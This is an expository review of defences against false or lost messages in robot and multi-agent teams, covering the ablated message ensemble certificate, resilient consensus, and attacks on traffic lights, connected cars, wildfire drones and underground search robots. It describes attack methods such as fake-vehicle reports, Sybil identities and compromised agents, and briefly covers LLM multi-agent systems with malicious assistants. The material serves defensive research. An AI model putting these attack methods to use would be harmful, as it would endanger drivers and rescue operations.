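A defence that stops every attacker in a test may still fail against a new one. The ablated message ensemble (AME) of Sun and colleagues has a certificate that holds for any attack that corrupts no more than a set number of messages. The certificate holds however false those messages are, and whether the attacker alters them in transit or sends them from a compromised robot.

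AME assumes that honest messages overlap, so a robot will usually choose the same action whichever few of them it reads. The method doesn't try to find the false messages.

### How the ensemble works

"Ablated" means that some messages are left out. The method has one step in training and two in operation:

1. In a simulator without attackers, the robot receives k randomly chosen messages at each step and ignores the rest. Its action policy learns to act on its own history and any k messages.
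2. After deployment, the robot forms every possible subset of k messages and runs the same policy on each subset.
3. If the actions are separate options, such as north or south, the robot takes the one with the most votes. If they are numbers, such as a speed, it takes the median. For an action with several numbers, it takes the median of each one separately.

There is only one network to train, so training takes no more computation than usual, but operation takes more. With ten robots and k = 2, each robot receives nine messages and runs its policy on all 36 pairs of them at every step. With 30 robots and k = 5, it would have to run the policy 118,755 times per step.

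### Why the guarantee holds

In a team of N robots, a robot receives N − 1 messages, of which C are corrupted. A subset of these messages is clean if it contains no corrupted message and tainted otherwise. Of the (N − 1 choose k) subsets of k messages, (N − 1 − C choose k) are clean.

For the median, more than half of the subsets must be clean:

(N − 1 − C choose k) > ½ · (N − 1 choose k).

Suppose every clean subset leads to a speed between 40 and 50. Only tainted subsets can produce a speed outside that range, and they make up less than half of the total, so the median stays within the range that honest messages alone would have produced.

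For a vote, the winning action needs more votes than there are tainted subsets:

u > (N − 1 choose k) − (N − 1 − C choose k),

where u is the number of votes for the winner. If 15 subsets are tainted and the winner has 16 votes, at least one vote came from a clean subset. The robot could therefore have chosen this action on honest messages alone. Sun and colleagues call such actions benign.

In a team of ten, each robot receives nine messages, which form 36 pairs when k = 2. If two messages are corrupted, 21 pairs are clean and 15 contain a corrupted message. The median guarantee holds because more than half of the pairs are clean, and the voting guarantee holds if the winner has at least 16 votes. If three messages are corrupted, only 15 pairs are clean and the median guarantee fails. Setting k to 1 restores it because six of the nine messages are clean.

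The robot doesn't need to know which messages are false, but someone has to choose C in advance. Given C, the robot can count the votes at every step and check whether the guarantee applies. An action that wins with too few votes for the guarantee may still be good, because the condition allows for the worst case, in which all the tainted subsets vote for the same bad action.

When there are too many subsets to run, the robot can use a random sample of them, but the guarantee then becomes probabilistic. In the example with two corrupted messages, a sample of five pairs has a clean majority 66% of the time, and the chance of having one at every step for ten steps is less than 2%. Sun and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier image-classification method, whose probabilistic guarantee weakens with each step.

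### From one action to a whole mission

A guarantee about each action doesn't automatically extend to the whole mission. For voting, the proof shows that if the conditions hold at every step, the team's total reward under attack is at least the lowest total the policy could earn with clean subsets of messages.

Sun and colleagues suggest estimating this worst total from runs during training. Those runs use random subsets, but an attacker may be able to favour the least helpful subset at every step. With nine agents, k = 2 and 200 steps, there are about 10²⁸⁹ possible sequences of subsets, so a sample is unlikely to include the worst one.

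For the median, the proof limits the loss of reward to

(ε_R + γ · V_max · ε_P) / (1 − γ).

ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions in the clean range. ε_P measures how differently two such actions can affect what happens next, V_max is the largest total reward in absolute value, and γ is the discount.

This limit is only useful if the actions in the clean range are nearly interchangeable. With rewards between −1 and 1 at each step and γ = 0.99, as in the earlier example of delayed messages, no attack can lower the discounted return by more than 200 anyway. If two actions earn the same immediate reward but their next-state probabilities differ by one percentage point (ε_P = 0.02), the limit is still 198.

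### Three experiments

Sun and colleagues tested AME on three tasks:

- **FoodCollector:** nine agents search for food of their own colour in an area with an obstacle and patches of poison. An agent that sees another agent's food sends that agent its own position and its distance to the food.
- **InventoryManager:** ten distributors restock three products for 300 buyers and tell one another what their buyers asked for.
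- **Image classification:** nine agents each see a patch of 5 by 5 pixels of a handwritten digit. They move around for five steps and then classify the digit together.

Only the third task used learned messages, which were vectors of 32 numbers. In the first two, the researchers fixed the content and format of the messages, so those experiments are closer to observation sharing.

All three experiments used k = 2. In FoodCollector and InventoryManager, the attackers targeted a single victim. In the image task, they corrupted some of the messages each agent received. Some attackers sent random messages or rearranged the demand figures. The adaptive attackers learned which messages would do the most harm.

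In FoodCollector and InventoryManager, undefended agents facing adaptive attackers sometimes did worse than agents that did not communicate. With AME, the victim earned about as much reward with one or two corrupted messages as with none. With three, which is more than the guarantee covers, it still did better than the alternatives.

AME also kept the image classifiers accurate under adaptive attack. Against random messages, it worked well even with six of the eight incoming messages corrupted, far more than the guarantee covers. This is probably because random messages rarely lead to the same wrong action.

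Adversarial training, the other defence in the comparison, did no better than no defence. Sun and colleagues suspect that the victim could not adapt because there were too many agents and the attackers could change the messages too much and in too many places. But Yu and colleagues found that adversarial training helped teams of five under strong attacks.

FoodCollector and InventoryManager leave out much of what makes robot teams difficult, because one agent's actions have no effect on the others. Tests on these tasks therefore can't show whether voting disturbs coordination. For example, two firefighting robots that vote on different messages might both drive to the same fire and leave another burning.

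In the image task, a false message from an earlier step could stay in an agent's recurrent memory and influence the policy's answer even when the current subset contains no false messages. The proof treats the robot's history as given and doesn't seem to cover this case, although the experiment does.

### When only one robot knows

Suppose one of nine teammates sees a fire, the other eight see nothing, and nobody is attacking. With k = 2, the fire report appears in 8 of the 36 pairs of messages. If the policy keeps the robot in place whenever neither message reports a fire, the robot stays put by 28 votes to 8.

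The table shows how many teammates must report the fire for the robot to go there, assuming that every subset with at least one report votes to go and every other subset votes to stay. It also shows how many corrupted messages the median guarantee allows.

| Messages per subset (k) | Subsets | Corrupted messages allowed | Reports needed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 36 | 2 | 3 |
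| 3 | 84 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 126 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 126 | 0 | 1 |

A single report wins the vote only when k is at least 5, which is also where the guarantee stops covering a single corrupted message. The two thresholds match because any one message appears in a share k / (N − 1) of the subsets, and once that share is large enough, a single message can decide the vote whether it is true or false.

An attack raises the number of reports needed. With k = 2 and two corrupted messages, the attacker can make all 15 tainted pairs vote to stay. Four reports then produce an 18–18 tie, so five of the seven honest teammates have to see the fire. If fewer do, the robot may stay put despite the fire, and that choice counts as benign because clean pairs voted for it.

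In the FoodCollector tests, a larger k raised the reward when there was no attack but lowered it under attack. Sun and colleagues recommend the largest k that still satisfies the median condition. InventoryManager suits this approach particularly well because every distributor samples the same demand, so any two reports contain much the same information.

Yu and colleagues found that AME performed poorly even without an attack in their three tasks, one of which was a version of FoodCollector. They attribute this to agents following the consensus, which also keeps them from getting information that only one teammate has. This may matter less in the original FoodCollector, where agents keep the latest message from each of eight teammates and several teammates may pass by the same food during an episode.

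Team size probably contributed too. In a team of five, each agent receives only four messages, so the median condition limits k to at most 1. The attacks also partly exceeded AME's limits, because the attacker altered each message with a fixed probability. If that probability is 30%, at least two of the four messages are altered 35% of the time, and no value of k protects against that.

Removing some corrupted messages before the vote would allow a larger k. To identify them, Sun and colleagues ran the policy on each message separately and measured how far the resulting action was from the median. Over twenty episodes, the two compromised agents stood out clearly from six honest ones. In a team of 30 with three corrupted messages, removing one of them would raise the largest safe k from 5 to 8. But if the robot removed an honest message by mistake and still raised k to 8, only 35% of the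 subsets would be free of corrupted messages and the guarantee would no longer hold. This mistake would be most likely with a message from a robot that has unique information, since that message also leads to an unusual action.

Voting among language models also depends on overlap between honest answers. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) protects a manager model from malicious assistants by choosing, for each subtask, the answer most consistent with a sufficiently large subset of the others. The proof requires that malicious assistants are a minority and that honest answers cluster around the correct one. The guarantee may fail if honest answers vary widely in quality.

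### Benign actions that do harm

An attacker can also exploit disagreement among clean subsets. In the example with two corrupted messages, suppose the 21 clean pairs give north 12 votes, east 7 and south 2. If the attacker gets all 15 tainted pairs to vote for south, south wins with 17 votes. That is more than 15, so the condition holds and south counts as benign, even though only 2 clean pairs chose it. The clean pairs' favourite is certain to win only if at least 19 of the 21 agree on it.

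The median has a different weakness, which is that it can be an unsafe action between two safe ones. Suppose a robot is driving towards a tree, and 11 clean pairs lead to "steer left" (−1) and 10 to "steer right" (+1). If the 15 tainted pairs all produce 0, the median is 0 and the robot drives into the tree, even though the action is within the clean range, as the theorem guarantees. Sun and colleagues accept that this range can contain unsafe actions, but argue that it is usually safe when the clean actions are similar. For example, a car that could safely drive at 40 or 50 miles per hour can also safely drive at 45.

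### When the count of corrupted messages is wrong

The guarantee depends on how many messages the attacker corrupts, not how much it changes them. With ten robots and k = 2, replacing two of the nine messages a robot receives with nonsense is within the limits, but slightly changing all nine is not, because no clean subset remains. Wu and colleagues' bit-flipping attacker is therefore outside the guarantee, since it can change every message a robot receives.

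Randomised smoothing also gives a certificate, but it limits the size of the changes instead. *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies it to language models that have to reach agreement in aerospace systems. The method repeatedly adds random noise to an agent's input and calculates how far an attacker could shift the input without changing the decision. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic. It could cover small changes to every message, but a large change to a single message can exceed its limit.

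False identities break the guarantee by adding messages. If a robot has nine honest teammates and k = 2, three invented robots leave 36 clean pairs out of 66, which is still a majority, but four leave 36 out of 78, which is less than half. With nine invented robots, half of all messages are false and even k = 1 fails. AME therefore needs either a list of genuine robots backed by message authentication or a reliable way to detect Sybil attacks.

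The method is also harder to apply to teams with different kinds of robot. The policy has to work with any k messages in any order, so Sun and colleagues concentrate on teams whose members all send messages in the same format. They expect the method to extend to mixed formats, but in a mixed firefighting team, a subset of k messages might come only from robots that can't see fires.

### Discarding extreme values

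AME compares actions, so the messages can use any code. Resilient consensus is a related method for robots that share a number with a fixed meaning, such as a heading or one coordinate of a meeting point. In ordinary consensus, each robot repeatedly moves its value towards the average of its neighbours' values until the team agrees. A single robot that never changes its value can eventually pull all the others to that value.

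The W-MSR algorithm, which *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) uses, protects against up to F such robots. At every step, a robot does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It discards the F highest values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the lowest values below its own.
3. It averages the remaining values with its own.

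Suppose F is 1, a robot's own value is 10, and its neighbours report 9, 11, 12 and 50. The robot discards 50 and 9 and averages 10, 11 and 12 to get 11. A plain average of all five values would be 18.4. The neighbour that reported 9 was probably honest, so the robot loses some information by protecting itself here too.

If the network has enough links, the honest robots eventually agree on a value within the range of their own starting values. As with AME's median, that value can still be wrong. For example, if one robot correctly places a fire far from where the others believe it is, they discard its report as extreme.

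Even a well-connected team can fail to agree. Suppose a team has two groups of three robots, and each robot is linked to the other two in its group and to one robot in the other group. The first group starts at 0 and the second at 10, F is 1, and nobody is attacking. Every robot has exactly one neighbour with a different value and discards that value. The groups therefore stay at 0 and 10 forever, although an attacker would have to remove three robots to split the network.

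If each robot has links to two robots in the other group, it discards one of their values and keeps the other. After one step, the groups are at 2.5 and 7.5, and they keep converging. This works because no robot sends false values, and protecting against one that does requires even more links.

Researchers measure this property as r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of robots, at least one group contains a robot with r or more neighbours outside that group. According to *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025), a robustness of 2F + 1 is enough when each honest robot has at most F misbehaving neighbours, even if these send different values to different robots. For F = 1, this means a 3-robust network. In the first version of the example, no robot has more than one neighbour in the other group, so the network is only 1-robust.

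Linking every robot to every other gives a team of n robots the highest possible robustness, which is n/2, rounded up. Ten robots can therefore reach 5, which is enough for F = 2. If misbehaving robots must send everyone the same value, a related condition applies, and ten fully linked robots can tolerate four of them. A radio broadcast that all the robots can hear comes close to enforcing this restriction.

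The condition is hard to check while robots move. Ten robots can form 28,501 pairs of non-overlapping groups, and 20 can form about 1.7 billion. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* gives this growth as the reason robustness is difficult to build into robot control. Researchers can calculate a minimum level of robustness from simpler properties of a network, but *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* finds these estimates too low to be useful for many networks. It instead looks for networks that reach maximum robustness with as few links as possible. Such a network would be a poor choice near a jammer because it has no links to spare.

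*Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (2025) deals with networks that change over time and have too few links for the usual guarantee. Its algorithm, BP-MSR, combines discarding extreme values with bootstrap percolation, in which a robot joins a group once enough of its neighbours have joined. The paper proves that some honest followers will reach agreement even where traditional algorithms fail. The guarantee doesn't cover the other followers, so a team would also need a plan for robots that never receive enough trustworthy values.

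## Wildfire, traffic and search and rescue

How long a robot can go without trustworthy messages depends on its job. A car can crash two seconds after it acts on a false report, while a robot exploring a mine can keep working alone and report later. The table lists traffic lights separately from cars because a false message to a traffic light mostly delays traffic.

| Setting | What the robots need to tell one another | How quickly a missing or false message does harm | Safe fallback | Kind of evidence |
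|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildfire | Where the fire is, where it has spread and which parts are out | Within minutes, or sooner if aircraft are nearby | Leave by an agreed route and land | Simulation and a laboratory demonstration for robot teams, operations for piloted drones |
| Traffic lights | Queues, waiting times and approaching vehicles | Over several signal changes | Road sensors or a fixed timing plan | Simulation |
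| Cooperating cars | Position, speed and braking | Within seconds | The car's own sensors and a longer gap to the car ahead | Simulation |
| Search and rescue | Maps, robot positions and survivors found | Minutes to hours, depending on the survivors | Keep searching alone, then return to radio range | Field competitions without attackers |

None of the studies and news reports used for this table documents an attack on a deployed robot team with learned communication. Such teams still seem rare outside laboratories, so the lack of known attacks is little evidence that they are secure.

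### Robots that sense and robots that act

In FireCommander, the firefighting simulation that Seraj and colleagues used, a fire spreads to a new location at every step and keeps burning at the old one. The action robots therefore need updates after the first report on where the fire has spread and which parts are still burning. If a false report sends an action robot four cells in the wrong direction, the robot loses eight steps going there and back, during which the fire spreads eight times.

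HetNet, the group's system of heterogeneous policy networks, trains one action policy for each class of robot, shared by all robots in that class. The same network can handle maps and teams of different sizes, which makes larger teams easier to train. In predator-capture-prey, the pursuit task with blind capture robots, a team first trained on a 5 by 5 map needed about 3 million training samples to do well on a 10 by 10 map, while a team that started from scratch needed about 15 million.

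The researchers compared HetNet with CommNet, TarMAC and two later systems, IC3Net and MAGIC. On the smallest fire map, with two perception robots and one action robot, only HetNet learned to do the task well. The size of its advantage is less clear, because the abstract gives an improvement of 5.84% to 707.65% on small maps, while the results section gives 5.91% to 1,131%. Both ranges compare how many steps the teams needed. A team that never finishes presumably runs until a time limit, so the highest percentages may mostly reflect the limit the researchers chose.

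They tested noise only in the pursuit task. At a poor signal-to-noise ratio, the team performed 4.57% worse than on a perfect channel. By the formula in the paper, about 2% of bits flip at this ratio, so a 16-bit message arrives intact 72% of the time.

Noise that increased with distance did much more damage. At the same ratio, a message from four cells away would have about 15% of its bits flipped and would arrive intact only 7% of the time. Real radio could be worse, because the formula divides signal strength by distance, while signals in the open weaken with the square of the distance. Long-distance messages matter in firefighting because the robot that finds a fire may be far from the one that can put it out.

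The demonstration on physical robots did not include an attacker, and the group left training on real robots to future work. It is therefore unknown how such a team would perform at a real fire.

### Drones over the Spokane fires

Robots at a real fire would share the air with crewed aircraft. In August 2026, three wildfires around Spokane, Washington, burned more than 10,000 acres and over 900 buildings, and unauthorised drones repeatedly interrupted the firefighting. Roebuck (2026), in *Civilian drones ground aircraft battling Wash. wildfires*, reported 26 incursions in one day, four in the path of firefighting aircraft. According to IBTimes UK's *Spokane Wildfires Prompt Federal Authorisation to Down Drones Disrupting Air Crews*, aircraft stayed on the ground for about 30 minutes on Sunday evening and nearly two hours on Monday, during the hottest part of the day.

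People were flying these drones, so the incidents were not attacks on a robot team, but they show how much disruption a single unidentified drone can cause. Firefighting aircraft must land when a drone enters the restricted airspace, according to KIRO 7's *‘We are done playing games:’ FBI deployed to Spokane to stop drones* (2026). Landing protects the crews but stops the water drops.

To keep the aircraft flying, federal officials authorised a task force led by the FBI to disable unauthorised drones. A task force member told The Spokesman-Review (*‘If you see a drone, call 911’*) that its electronic countermeasures break the link between a drone and its controller. Officers then find the pilot and get them to bring it down. The task force had detected 41 drones in four days.

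Such measures could also cut off an authorised robot team, depending on how they work, which the official did not explain. If they interfere with everything on a channel, nearby robots using that channel will lose messages, as they would under jamming, but other robots may keep their links if the measures target only one drone's link. The reports from Spokane mention no effect on authorised drones, but such drones do fly at wildfires. The Center Square's *DNR has blunt message for UAV operators* describes earlier fires in Spokane County where the incident crew used its own drones to look for pockets of heat.

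A robot team can lose more links than a single piloted drone because its members also need to communicate with one another. When a link fails, hovering until it returns may be safe over an empty field, but not over a wildfire. An official quoted in KUNC's *Numerous drone incursions over Spokane fires the latest example of dangerous trend* says that aircraft may be anywhere from the ground to several thousand feet above a fire. Authorised robots that lost contact and hovered there could force the firefighting aircraft to land again.

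A better fallback is for a flying robot to leave by a route agreed with the fire's managers before take-off, then land. An action robot on the ground could finish putting out the last fire it confirmed, as long as it still has a safe way out. The managers could also tell the task force where and when the authorised robots will fly and which channels they use.

KUNC reports that officials are working on ways to find drone operators through remote ID, a signal that drones broadcast to identify themselves. The same signal could mark authorised robots, but an intruder could copy it unless the robots also authenticated their messages.

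### Two counts of drone incursions

Official counts of drones at wildfires in 2025 differ by a factor of about four. KUNC reports that officials logged 53 wildfire drone incursions that year, and 19 in 2026 up to 20 July. A Forest Service article on DVIDS, the US military's media service, gives 218 drone sightings over active wildfires in 2025. It attributes 184 of these to the Eaton and Palisades fires in Los Angeles, where people reported drones inside the restricted airspace.

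Leaving out those two fires doesn't explain the difference, because it would reduce the larger figure to 34, not 53. One count may treat repeated sightings at the same fire as one incursion, but neither source explains its method.

Detection equipment affects the totals too. In Spokane, the FBI task force detected almost as many drones in four days as the lower national count for all of 2025. A rise in the figures may therefore partly reflect better detection. The Forest Service article quotes an aviation safety official who suspects the true number is higher than reported, because crews often lack the equipment or visibility to detect drones.

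### False vehicle data and traffic lights

Connected traffic lights receive the positions and speeds of approaching vehicles by radio and use them to decide which direction gets a green light and for how long. Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks* that hardware in the signal cabinet prevents conflicting directions from getting a green light at the same time and enforces minimum and maximum green times. Because of these limits, the harm from false data is mostly delay.

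A different group from the ScatterID one studied I-SIG, a system that calculates traffic signal times with conventional optimisation instead of a learned policy. The attacker uses one hacked car with a valid certificate to send data about vehicles that don't exist. The attacker doesn't know how I-SIG works, so it trains a simple model to predict the signal times from traffic data, then looks for the false data that would change those times most.

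In simulation, adding one false vehicle each time I-SIG planned its signals raised total delay by 19%. The vehicle seemed to approach very slowly, which changed the expected arrival time I-SIG uses for planning. A second attack, in which the car invented up to ten vehicles at a time, raised total delay by only 23%.

*Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier attack on I-SIG that did more damage, also using false data from a single vehicle. Trend Micro's *Study: Single Connected Car Can Trick Smart Traffic Lights* reports that I-SIG normally cuts delay by 27% and that the attack could raise it by 68%, so delay would be 23% higher than without I-SIG (0.73 × 1.68 = 1.23). Part of the difference between the attacks may come from the attacker's knowledge, because Huang and colleagues say the earlier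 study assumed access to the source code.

These figures can help a city decide whether to switch I-SIG off during an attack. Switching it off would reduce delay in the attack that raises delay by 68%, but would add delay in the one that raises it by 23%, because delay under I-SIG would still be about 10% lower than under the older control (0.73 × 1.23 = 0.90). This comparison is rough because the two groups used different simulations.

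### Attacks on learned signal control

Learned traffic signal controllers can receive the same kind of false reports. Qu, Tang and Ma (2021), in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, trained groups of simulated vehicles to send false information so that they would get through traffic faster. Vehicles that coordinated their false reports did better than those that acted separately, but the effect shrank as more vehicles joined, possibly because they were competing for the same green time.

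In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) tested how much an attacker needs to know. They simulated a real intersection in Cologne with traffic arriving from four directions. Every ten seconds, a learned controller receives the queue length and the waiting time of the first vehicle in each of eight lanes, then chooses one of eight combinations of green lights. The attacker controls the reports from one direction and can only add fake vehicles to that direction's two queues.

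The main attack trains a copy of the controller using the only things the attacker can see, the queues in its own direction and the controller's choices, then uses the copy to decide how many vehicles to add. The researchers compared this attack with random additions and with always reporting the longest queue allowed. Each cell shows the average waiting time in seconds, which was 5.3 without an attack.

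| Attack | Up to 10 false vehicles per lane | Up to 20 false vehicles per lane |
|---|---|---|
| Random additions | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| Chosen with a copy of the controller | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| Always the longest queue allowed | 17.5 | 28.4 |

The simplest rule did at least as much damage as the copied controller. An attacker who flips bits in a learned message has to find out what the bits mean, but here the attacker already knows that a longer queue gets more green time. Keeping the controller's network secret would therefore offer little protection. In a separate comparison, the average wait rose to 17.0 seconds when the attacker had access to the real network and to 16.4 seconds when it had only a copy.

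Most of the added delay fell on other drivers. With ten false vehicles per lane, the average wait fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds in the attacker's direction and rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds in the other three. The attacker's direction got a green light 66% of the time instead of 46%. A city that measured only the average wait for the whole intersection would miss this difference between directions.

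Switching to a fixed timing plan, the natural fallback because it needs no reports, would have increased the average delay at this intersection. The fixed plan produced an average wait of 38.9 seconds, longer than under any attack in the table. The plan may not have suited this traffic, so a better-tuned one could change the result. If the intersection has cameras or road sensors, using them in place of the false reports would be better still.

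Message authentication would not stop an attacker who has taken over a roadside unit that sends the queue reports. An attacker with only a car needs several false identities to fill a queue, so detecting such Sybil attacks would help.

Saleh and colleagues also suggest checking whether a queue could have grown as fast as reported. If at most one vehicle can join a lane every two seconds, a report that the lane's queue grew by ten vehicles in ten seconds must be false. An adaptive attacker could get past this check by adding false vehicles gradually. The researchers have not tested these defences, but recommend testing them against adaptive attackers.

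### Messages between traffic lights

The attacks described so far targeted a single intersection. Neighbouring traffic lights can also share information, for example so that one can prepare for vehicles the other has just released. *HALight* (2026) trained controllers with perfect links, then tested them in simulation with packet loss of up to 50% or delays of up to five steps. Average travel time changed by less than about 0.6 seconds.

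This is a much better result than in Simple Tag, where a team trained on perfect links lost almost all its reward under heavy loss. One reason may be that each controller still receives data about its own intersection. Long gaps in a neighbour's messages are also rare at 50% random loss, where the chance of losing five in a row is about 3%. Cutting the link completely would be a harder test and would show whether the controllers needed these messages at all.

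*BARD-MARL* (2026) looks for compromised controllers in a simulated network of traffic lights that learn which neighbours' information to use. The attacks change what a controller observes or which signals it shows, for example by keeping it on one setting. After a run, a detector examines each controller's observations, actions, rewards and learned communication links. The other controllers can then cut their links to any it flags.

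Cutting the links stops bad information from spreading but doesn't restore normal signals at the compromised intersection. To restore them, an operator would have to take control of the intersection or switch it to a safe timing plan. Because the detector needs data from a whole run, traffic may also be disrupted for some time before anyone responds.

### False messages between cars

Cars have much less time to react. Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, simulated an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles, including 374 attackers. Another 150 could change speed in response to messages, but they followed conventional rules instead of learned policies. Each vehicle normally reported its position and speed once a second.

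In one case, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 metres per second, or about 166 kilometres per hour. The car behind it acted on the report, sped up from almost a standstill and hit the stationary car two seconds later at 6.6 metres per second. That left barely enough time for another two messages, so waiting for several reports to agree would not help much. A radar or camera could have shown at once that the car ahead was not moving.

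False reports about speed and forward motion raised the number of collisions from 66 to 105. The nine other attack runs had between 60 and 76 collisions, sometimes fewer than the 66 without an attack, so small differences may be due to chance. The increase of 39 is much larger, but only 17 of the 105 collisions involved a car that was acting on a falsified message. The rest of the increase may come from indirect effects or chance.

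These numbers do not predict what would happen on real roads. The group switched off the simulator's normal rule for keeping a safe distance whenever a car was following a command based on messages, which may also help explain the 66 collisions without an attack. It tested only one traffic scenario, with fixed random seeds and without message authentication.

An attack can also affect a car that never acts on a false message. In another run, a stationary attacker falsely reported that it was accelerating, so car A behind it began to move. Car A then truthfully reported its own movement, and car B received this message and began to move too, about a second after car A had reacted. Car A's message was authentic and true, so checking its sender and content would not have protected car B.

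In both examples, a message made a car speed up. A simple fallback would let messages slow a car down but never raise its speed above what its own sensors show to be safe. This should prevent crashes like the first one and stop A from setting off B. False warnings could still make cars brake without cause, which can be dangerous if another vehicle is close behind. Longer gaps between cars reduce that risk but also reduce how many cars the road can carry.

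Language models could help cars judge messages. *SafeCoop* (2025) studies cars that each run a language model and exchange information, and adds agents that check the messages. These agents reduced the harm from attacks in 32 simulated driving scenarios. Their best F1 score for detecting corrupted channels, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct, was 67%. If the two shares were equal, the system would miss about a third of the attacks and about a third of its alarms would be false, so a car should not rely on this check alone.

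### Radio links underground

Search and rescue has the best field evidence on lost messages. In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency, teams of robots explored unknown underground sites and looked for objects. A team earned points for an object only after its location reached a base station outside, so a lost connection could keep the team from scoring.

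*System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021), from the CTU-CRAS-NORLAB team, explains that tunnels, shielded rooms and reinforced concrete walls can make a stable radio link impossible. The team's Wi-Fi weakened quickly with distance, so a second radio system with a range of roughly 300 metres took over. A third provided extra coverage with small relay modules that the larger robots could drop.

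Several other teams also used relays. In *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), legged robots and a rover formed a network with the base station, and some of the legged robots carried extra relays, called breadcrumbs, which they dropped when the human supervisor told them to. In the competition's earlier rounds, described in *CERBERUS* (2022), the rover also carried a high-gain antenna to stay connected to the base.

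A robot can drop relays on command only while it can still receive the supervisor's commands. A robot that can detect a weakening signal and drop the relay itself would avoid this problem. It also has to decide how weak the signal may become first, because every relay dropped early leaves one fewer for the deeper parts of the site.

A chain of relays can limit how much data gets through. The CSIRO Data61 team, in *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021), found that its first system lost half its bandwidth at each relay. After five relays, only about 3% would be left, which may be enough to report a position but not to send a detailed map. A chain also fails if any relay in it fails. If each relay works 95% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of five works only 77% of the time.

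*NeBula* (2021) describes the network of another team, CoSTAR, which used relays dropped by its robots. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) reports that as the team moved to larger sites with more robots, it needed to know how much data each robot had to send and how much bandwidth to expect at different places, so it added a model to predict link quality. A robot could use such predictions to choose where to stop and send a large map, instead of finding out after a long drive that the link was too slow.

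The competition provides strong evidence that robots lose contact underground, but its sites were not real collapsed buildings. Rubble may block radio differently and can shift during a search. The competition also had no attackers, and it did not directly test learned messages because the robots exchanged maps, positions and other information in formats that engineers had designed.

### Searching without contact

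Robots underground need to keep working without instructions. The CERBERUS robots could explore with little supervision. When one of CSIRO Data61's robots, or a group of them, lost contact and gathered enough important information, it returned to radio range. The robots could do this separately or agree on which of them should go.

A robot searching beyond radio range has to decide how much information to gather before returning to report. Suppose it is ten minutes out of range and finds three survivors. Returning after each one would take an hour of travel, if the robot goes back in each time. Returning once at the end would take only ten minutes, but rescuers would learn of the first survivor later, and the robot could get stuck before it reported anything. An immediate report is probably worth the trip for a living survivor, but a map of an empty corridor can wait.

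During such long silences, a robot can't rely on predicting where its teammates are. It is better for the robots to divide up the site and agree on a time and place to meet before they lose contact. If one fails to return, the others know which area may still need searching.

A false report of a survivor wastes a trip, but the rescuers discover the mistake when they arrive, whereas a false report that an area is empty may keep anyone from going there at all. A robot can therefore act on one credible report of a survivor, but the team should ask for a second check before it crosses an area off the search list, at least where survivors are likely. An area with no report should stay on the list.

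The team must also be able to accept old messages, such as those from a robot that returns after half an hour. If the messages have authenticated time stamps, the receiver can add their contents to its map without treating them as current. For example, it can record that a corridor was clear half an hour ago but still send a robot to check whether rubble has blocked it since.
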